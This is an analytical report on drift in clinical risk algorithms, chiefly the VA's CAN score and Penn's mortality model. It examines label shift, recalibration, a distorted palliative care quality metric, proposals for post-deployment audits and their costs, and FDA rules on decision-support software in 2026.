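The veterans' data look mostly like what *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls "label shift", a change in the outcome rate. Between December 2018 and December 2019, the mean predicted risk stayed at 3.9% while the outcome rate fell to 3.1%, so anyone monitoring only the scores would have missed the change.

### Why recalibration leaves the list unchanged

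That gap between predicted and actual risk is a calibration fault, and recalibration could correct it. It would not change which veterans the VA flags, because Platt scaling preserves the order of patients. So does isotonic regression, another common method, which replaces the smooth curve with a staircase that never goes down. (It can put two patients on the same step, but it can't make them trade places.)

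Kolla and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They write that recalibrating the raw scores "may not be appropriate" for adjusting classifications, because CAN is a percentile ranking. That is too cautious, since recalibration cannot change the classifications. Their advice to recalibrate after small, frequent shifts suits a tool with a cutoff in predicted risk, such as Penn's, much better than it suits CAN.

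Retraining would add little here, because the ranking had barely changed. The VA could raise PPV by flagging fewer people, for example with a cutoff in recalibrated risk, so that the list shrinks when the outcome becomes rarer, but this would lower the TPR. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many veterans the care teams can look after. A rank cutoff, by contrast, keeps their workload predictable.

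### Why fewer veterans had the outcome

About 40,000 fewer veterans had a recorded hospitalization or death after the December 2019 score than after the December 2018 score. Kolla and colleagues offer general reasons for such changes, including public health, better data and a different mix of patients, but do not settle on one.

Part of the answer may be that veterans were going to other hospitals. The MISSION Act, which took effect in June 2019, made it easier for them to get VA-funded care outside the VA. *Health Care Access Expansions and Use of Veterans Affairs and Other Hospitals* had already linked similar, earlier expansions to less use of VA hospitals and more use of community ones. In *Intensive Care Unit Admissions Purchased or Delivered by Veterans*, Hahn, Naiditch and colleagues (2025) counted intensive-care admissions from 2019 to 2023. Annual admissions to VA hospitals fell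 from 62,982 to 49,584, while VA-funded admissions elsewhere rose from 143,030 to 209,953, with a sharp increase soon after the act.

If the CAN outcome counts only stays in VA hospitals, some of the "false positives" were patients admitted to other hospitals. *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care* describes the 90-day risk as the risk of VA hospitalization, and Parikh and Linn's 2021 study notes that the VA's data warehouse does not routinely capture outside care. But *Risk of Hospital Readmissions and Association With Receipt of Post‐Hospitalization Care Coordination* describes the same warehouse as including stays that the VA pays for. Kolla and colleagues do not specify which stays they counted.

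The shift to community hospitals probably explains only part of the fall in the outcome rate. Intensive-care admissions at VA hospitals fell by 21% over four years, while the outcome rate fell by almost as much in one. This reasoning assumes that other admissions followed a similar course.

Kolla and colleagues had one score per veteran per year, always from December, so they could not detect seasonal swings or date the drop more closely than to a 12-month interval. They acknowledge this, and also that the results come from a single health system and that newer versions of CAN may behave differently. Their outcomes end in March 2021, so they could not tell whether the rate later recovered. They also included veterans who were in hospital when scored, whom the VA leaves out of its weekly scoring, so the tool's PPV in daily use may have been somewhat different.

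### What a steady quality metric can hide

The fall in PPV has practical consequences, whatever caused it. In 2016, a care manager who phoned every flagged veteran would have made about 5.5 calls for each one who was about to be hospitalized or die. By 2020, the number had risen to seven, so a program with a fixed budget would reach fewer of the people it is meant for.

Kolla and colleagues make a subtler argument using a quality metric that several VA offices use, the share of high-risk veterans (those with a CAN score of at least 90) who received a palliative care visit. Palliative care treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness. The metric looked steady while the group of veterans classed as high-risk changed.

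| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged veterans with a palliative care visit (the metric) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| False positives among all flagged veterans | 81.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| False positives among flagged veterans with a visit | 61.2% | 64.7% | 69.1% |

The paper's table labels the last two rows "FPR", but they are shares of flagged veterans, and the middle row is 100% minus PPV. The actual FPR in 2020 was 8.8%.

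The rise from 61.2% to 69.1% is the most striking result in the study, and the intervals (60.5% to 62.0%, and 68.3% to 69.8%) do not overlap. The number of flagged veterans who received palliative care and then had the outcome fell from about 6,200 to 4,700. Parikh argued in the interview that officials could conclude from such a metric that care was stable or improving when the algorithm was misidentifying patients.

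But the published figures also show how likely each group was to get a visit. In 2018, 38.8% of the flagged veterans with a visit had the outcome, as did 18.45% of all flagged veterans. The visit rate among flagged veterans with the outcome was therefore

$$\frac{2.89\% \times 38.8\%}{18.45\%} \approx 6.1\%$$

By the same method, 6.0% of flagged veterans with the outcome received palliative care in 2020. Among flagged veterans without the outcome, the share was 2.2% in both years. Each group received palliative care about as often as before, and the mix of recipients changed because fewer veterans had the outcome.

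This also reverses the direction of the distortion here. Veterans with the outcome get visits nearly three times as often as those without it, so when their share of the list shrinks, the metric falls even if care stays the same. With 2018 visit rates and the 2020 mix, it would have dropped from 2.89% to about 2.73%; it actually dropped to 2.76%. An official comparing the two years would have seen a slight decline in care that had not happened. The effect is small, but a hospital whose funding depended on the metric could fairly have objected.

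A false positive from CAN is also probably not a mistake for the purposes of palliative care. Parikh remarked that palliative care can benefit patients who are not close to death, although he thought the drift still undermined the algorithm's purpose. The care may even create false positives, because a veteran whose symptoms are under control may avoid a hospital stay. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the general problem that when a prediction leads to treatment, the treatment can change the outcome used to test the prediction.

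Even a correctly flagged veteran may not need palliative care. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* notes that many veterans with high CAN scores have no life-threatening illness and score high because of serious mental illness or frequent admissions. When Parikh and colleagues sorted veterans with scores of 75 or more into 30 subgroups, two-year mortality ranged from 0.9% to 45.6%. Such a mixed group was a poor denominator for a palliative care metric even in 2018, before PPV fell.

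One of the VA's CAN models that predict only death would suit the purpose better, but it might underestimate Black veterans' risk. List and colleagues cite an early, unpublished analysis suggesting that the one-year death model flags too few of them. This may be because age is the model's most influential input and Black veterans die younger on average.

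## The case for required monitoring and the objections to it

Parikh called for audits of clinical algorithms before he had measured drift in any of them. In February 2019 he, Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and Amol Navathe of Penn published *Regulation of Predictive Analytics in Medicine* in the journal Science. They addressed it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. Axios' *Scientists call for rules on evaluating predictive AI in medicine* lists the five standards they proposed:

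- The FDA should confirm that an algorithm brings a clinical benefit, such as longer survival or fewer misdiagnoses.
- Regulators should compare it with a suitable benchmark, such as the performance of specialists.
- Developers should define its inputs precisely enough for it to work at other hospitals, and should train it on broadly representative patients.
- Guidance should cover what clinicians are to do in response to its predictions.
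- Rigorous audits should continue after the FDA has cleared it.

The audits were to resemble the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's program for spotting safety problems with drugs already on the market. In *Man vs. Machine*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with both men, Navathe said that much of the data on an algorithm's use may never reach the FDA, so hospitals would have to help judge what was working. Parikh was confident at the time that the agency could handle the task.

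According to Axios, the audits are needed because deep-learning tools may add new variables after release. Glickman (2019), in *Rise of the Machines in Cancer and Other Areas of Health Care*, stresses that a bias may appear only once a tool is in wide use, and Medical Xpress' *Health policy analysts call for more stringent rules for AI medical applications* (2019) cites changes in the underlying data. Penn's algorithm and the CAN score did not add new variables, so changing data is the reason most relevant to Parikh's later studies.

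The comparison with drugs is limited because an algorithm's errors can be harder to detect. A bleed caused by a drug appears in the patient's record, but nothing in the record marks the error when a patient dies without a serious illness conversation because a score was too low. Finding that error requires comparing old predictions with outcomes.

### Who would have to do what

By 2025 Parikh could base his argument on two studies of drift. Kolla and colleagues ended the veterans paper with four policy recommendations, and Parikh added proposals for hospitals in his interview with HMP Global Learning Network.

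| Proposal | Who would act | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Performance audits for "postmarket recertification" | Not specified | "Regular" |
| Standards for acceptable drift, and advice to update | Regulators | Not specified |
| Alerts to users when drift is likely to harm care | Hospitals | In real time |
| Staff training on drift | Institutions | Not specified |
| Recalibration for small, frequent shifts; retraining for large, lasting ones | Not specified | As drift occurs |
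| Governance committees that review tools and their effects | Hospitals and health systems | Continuously |
| A plan for when to recalibrate or suspend a tool | Hospitals and health systems | In advance |
| A pause for quality metrics that have become invalid | Health systems | During disruptions |

The audits come closest to a legal requirement. Kolla and colleagues compare them to the surveillance that the FDA mandates for drugs, and want them to cover both a tool's accuracy and shifts in its patients and clinical setting. The term "recertification" suggests that a tool could fail and have to be withdrawn. But Kolla and colleagues do not specify who would run the audits, how often, or what would happen if a tool failed. It is also unclear what recertification would mean for a tool that was never certified, and they mention no FDA clearance for CAN.

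Regulators have an even weaker role. Kolla and colleagues write that guidelines "could" set standards for acceptable drift and "recommend" timely updates. Under this wording, a regulator would advise a hospital to fix a drifting tool but would not order it to.

Regular audits also fall far short of continuous monitoring. The number of flagged visits at Penn dipped but had probably recovered by December 2020, so an auditor who checked the latest month's flags every January would have seen nothing wrong.

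Real-time alerts could fill that gap, but they can't rely on outcomes that aren't known for 90 or 180 days. Parikh suggests tracking inputs instead, such as the share of patients with missing laboratory tests or the use of telehealth. This would have given a useful warning at Penn. For the veterans, it would probably have missed the largest change, a fall in the outcome rate that the scores did not reflect. A hospital therefore needs to check inputs early and outcomes later.

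A standard for acceptable drift must also specify a measure. In January 2025 Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that no standard existed for monitoring a deployed algorithm. Kolla and colleagues suggest positive predictive value (PPV) and false-positive rate for tools that predict hospitalization, where false alarms waste effort. For mortality tools that guide palliative care, where missed patients are the main concern, they suggest true-positive rate. These choices are sensible, but simply limiting how far PPV may fall would be a mistake. If regulators had allowed a fall of three points, even a perfect algorithm used instead of CAN would have failed, because the outcome became rarer.

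The advance plan is the most useful of Parikh's proposals for hospitals. He complains that repairs often come only after a retrospective study, and his own work illustrates this. The Penn preprint appeared two years after the first lockdown, and the veterans study appeared more than four years after its last outcomes. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) describes what such a plan could contain: warning and stop thresholds, a named person who approves each update, and a way to return to the previous version. It recommends retraining only after an investigation finds the cause, which is a better rule than Kolla and colleagues' approach of choosing based on the size and duration of the shift.

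Parikh would also pause a quality metric that has become invalid, so that it doesn't decide funding or performance ratings. Pausing a metric takes little effort and doesn't depend on repairing the algorithm successfully. However, officials would have to know that the metric was invalid. The VA's palliative care figure stayed steady, so it would have alarmed only people who also checked the outcomes.

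### What an audit costs

Hospitals may not have the staff to monitor algorithms. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that an audit of two models there took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. He also asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%, a hypothetical figure. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, doubted that any US health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use.

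*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), the original study, confirms Shah's figures. The team audited two models that predict death within a year, one from the records company Epic and one from Stanford, in primary care, inpatient oncology and general hospital medicine. Waiting for deaths would have taken too long, so they asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care), and treated a "no" as a stand-in for death. They messaged 79 primary care clinicians about 386 patients, offered chocolates in return, and got 344 answers.

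In inpatient oncology, the audit found that Epic's model flagged only 27% of the cases in which doctors would not have been surprised if the patient died, compared with 89% for Stanford's model. It flagged none of the 13 such cases among Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other".

The method saved time but made the results somewhat less reliable. Lu and colleagues cite 16 earlier studies in which the surprise question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who died, so the audit measured agreement with doctors more than accuracy. The doctors could also see the flags from Stanford's model, and one of the two oncologists sometimes looked at them before answering, which favored that model.

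The samples were also too small to track modest drift. None contained more than 133 positive cases. If Penn had run two audits with that many deaths in each, before and during the pandemic, the margin of error on the change in its random-encounter TPR (from 71.5% to 59.8%) would have been about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.715 \times 0.285}{133} + \frac{0.598 \times 0.402}{133}} \approx 11\ \text{points}$$

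The fall was 11.7 points, so such audits would barely have detected it.

Even so, 115 hours is only about three weeks of one person's work. At the same rate, a hospital that audited 50 models every year would need roughly 2,900 hours, or between one and two full-time employees. A large hospital could afford that, though a small one might struggle. The time an audit takes from start to finish is a bigger obstacle than the hours of work. Lu and colleagues name poor demographic data and lack of access to data as the most common barriers to routine audits. A repeat audit should take less work, since the team would already have its data and code and could use recorded deaths instead of the survey.

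The benefit can be estimated just as roughly. Penn's missing flags in late 2020 may have led to 50 to 70 fewer serious illness conversations. Auditing one model would take half of Stanford's 115 hours, or about an hour per conversation. An audit would be worth that time if it led to a prompt repair, but one lasting eight months could not.

Shah's worry about cost is not an argument against requiring such audits, since he is the senior author of the Stanford study, in which he and his coauthors urge those responsible for AI models to require them before deployment. If Califf doubts that any hospital can check its own tools, his doubt is too sweeping, because Penn and Stanford both did so. But both are wealthy academic centers, and Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor their products. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most deployed clinical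 AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

Parikh answers that health systems should budget for monitoring or make sure vendors provide it. Vendors have the expertise but also a reason to report good results, so a hospital that relies on one would still need an outside check.

Another objection, made in ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, is that FDA oversight across a product's whole life favors vendors who already know how to satisfy regulators, and so concentrates the market. Simple requirements would reduce this effect. Any hospital that runs an algorithm can count its weekly flags and missing inputs, and these two counts would have revealed most of what went wrong at Penn.

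Requiring updates to tools would carry its own risk, because an update can make a model worse, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) warns. Regulators therefore have good reason to require checks but leave the choice of repair to people who have investigated the cause.

### Surveillance only for unpredictable tools

Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, accept that some AI needs checks after release but want far fewer of them. Kev Coleman is a research fellow at the Paragon Health Institute, which published the paper, and Michael Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health. They would add special surveillance only for AI devices that are unpredictable and carry a medium or high risk of harm. They call a device "unpredictable" if it may give different outputs for identical inputs, whether minutes or years apart.

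They divide these devices by the source of the variation. If a device's design is stable but it adapts its outputs as it analyzes new data, the manufacturer would revalidate it periodically, mainly by rerunning the test data from its original FDA review. The intervals would lengthen as long as the results held steady. If the variation is built into the programming, hospitals would monitor the device in use, tracking errors, safety events and signs of degradation through their records systems. A voluntary registry would compare results across health systems and alert the FDA, the manufacturer and the hospitals to problems.

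Required monitoring would catch some real failures. Sandy Aronson of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, told KFF Health News that a tool for finding research on DNA variants gave different results when his team repeated a question within a short period. Under Coleman and Pencina's proposal, such a tool would qualify for monitoring if its errors could seriously harm patients.

But the proposal would miss the kind of drift that Parikh studies. Coleman and Pencina list decision trees and linear regression among the methods that always return the same output for the same input. Penn's algorithm is a sum of decision trees and CAN is a logistic regression, so both would give an identical record the same score in 2016 and 2020, and neither counts as unpredictable.

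Even if regulators included these tools, revalidating them on their original test data would not detect drift, because a fixed model gets the same result on the same data every time. Penn's model would always score an AUC of 0.87 on its 2016 patients, so the gaps between its tests would keep growing while its performance on current patients worsened. Coleman and Pencina allow tests on data from health systems, which could reveal the problem, but they treat these tests as optional.

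Coleman and Pencina's definition does not distinguish changes in an AI system from changes in the context around a constant system. This gap is large because most medical AI now in use is still effectively "locked", according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026). *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms* reports that the FDA calls an algorithm locked if it does not change and always gives the same result for the same input. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning* (2026), a law review article, treats the two kinds of change as separate problems.

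Their registry would suit fixed models because it compares results from current patients at many hospitals. Regulators could keep the registry and the limit to tools that can do real harm, but drop the test for varying outputs. Penn's prompts or the CAN score would then qualify if a missed conversation or a wasted phone call counted as real harm, though many people would consider both less serious than a missed stroke.

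### What US law requires in 2026

The FDA can require monitoring only if a tool is legally a medical device, and Congress has excluded some decision-support software from that category since 2016. The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29. To escape the device definition, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors.
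- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria need not comply with FDA device rules before or after release, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The health secretary can issue a formal order canceling the exclusion for a particular kind of software, but only after finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

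The criteria depend on what software does, so they don't exempt software built by hospitals or the VA. Penn's algorithm could fail the last criterion. Parikh told Knowledge at Wharton that it was sometimes hard to tell which variables mattered most in the cancer algorithm, and a doctor who gets only a text message can't easily review the sum of many decision trees. The algorithm might also fail the first criterion, because it uses the lowest, highest and latest of a patient's test results, and the FDA counts repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern. CAN's fixed weights are easier to explain, as long as clinicians can see them.

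These readings are uncertain, and the FDA might not act on them. In January 2026 it said it would not enforce device rules (a policy called enforcement discretion) for some software that makes a single recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this applies only when just one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Penn's prompt to consider a conversation might qualify if doctors could review its basis. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* describes the changes as leaning toward deregulation.

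The FDA probably has less authority over CAN's use in quality metrics and in planning new facilities, since Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the agency's authority does not cover administrative software. The FDA, the regulator Parikh invokes most often, may therefore be unable to regulate the misleading palliative care metric, which is one of his main arguments for oversight.

Even for a device, current rules do not guarantee that anyone will notice drift. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024), surveillance of devices after release concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths rather than on continued performance. Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA require a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a marketed device, but Coleman and Pencina report that the agency considers this authority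 limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on "predetermined change control plans", a manufacturer can have planned changes to an AI device reviewed along with the device, then make them without a new application. These plans resemble the ones Parikh wants from hospitals, and they remove one obstacle to retraining. But they are optional for manufacturers, and the guidance does not require hospitals to look for drift.

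Such guidance is also not binding. The FDA says in its decision-support document that "should" means something is suggested, not required. If it issued the guidelines on drift that Kolla and colleagues propose, hospitals could legally ignore them. Requiring audits of all clinical algorithms would take binding rules and, for software outside the device definition, probably an act of Congress.

Such rules may still come. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced in January 2026 that the agency was developing a new regulatory framework for AI, though he presented the accompanying changes as a way to promote innovation and investment. The VA runs CAN, holds the outcome data and sets the quality metrics, so it could order yearly audits of the score itself without waiting for that framework.
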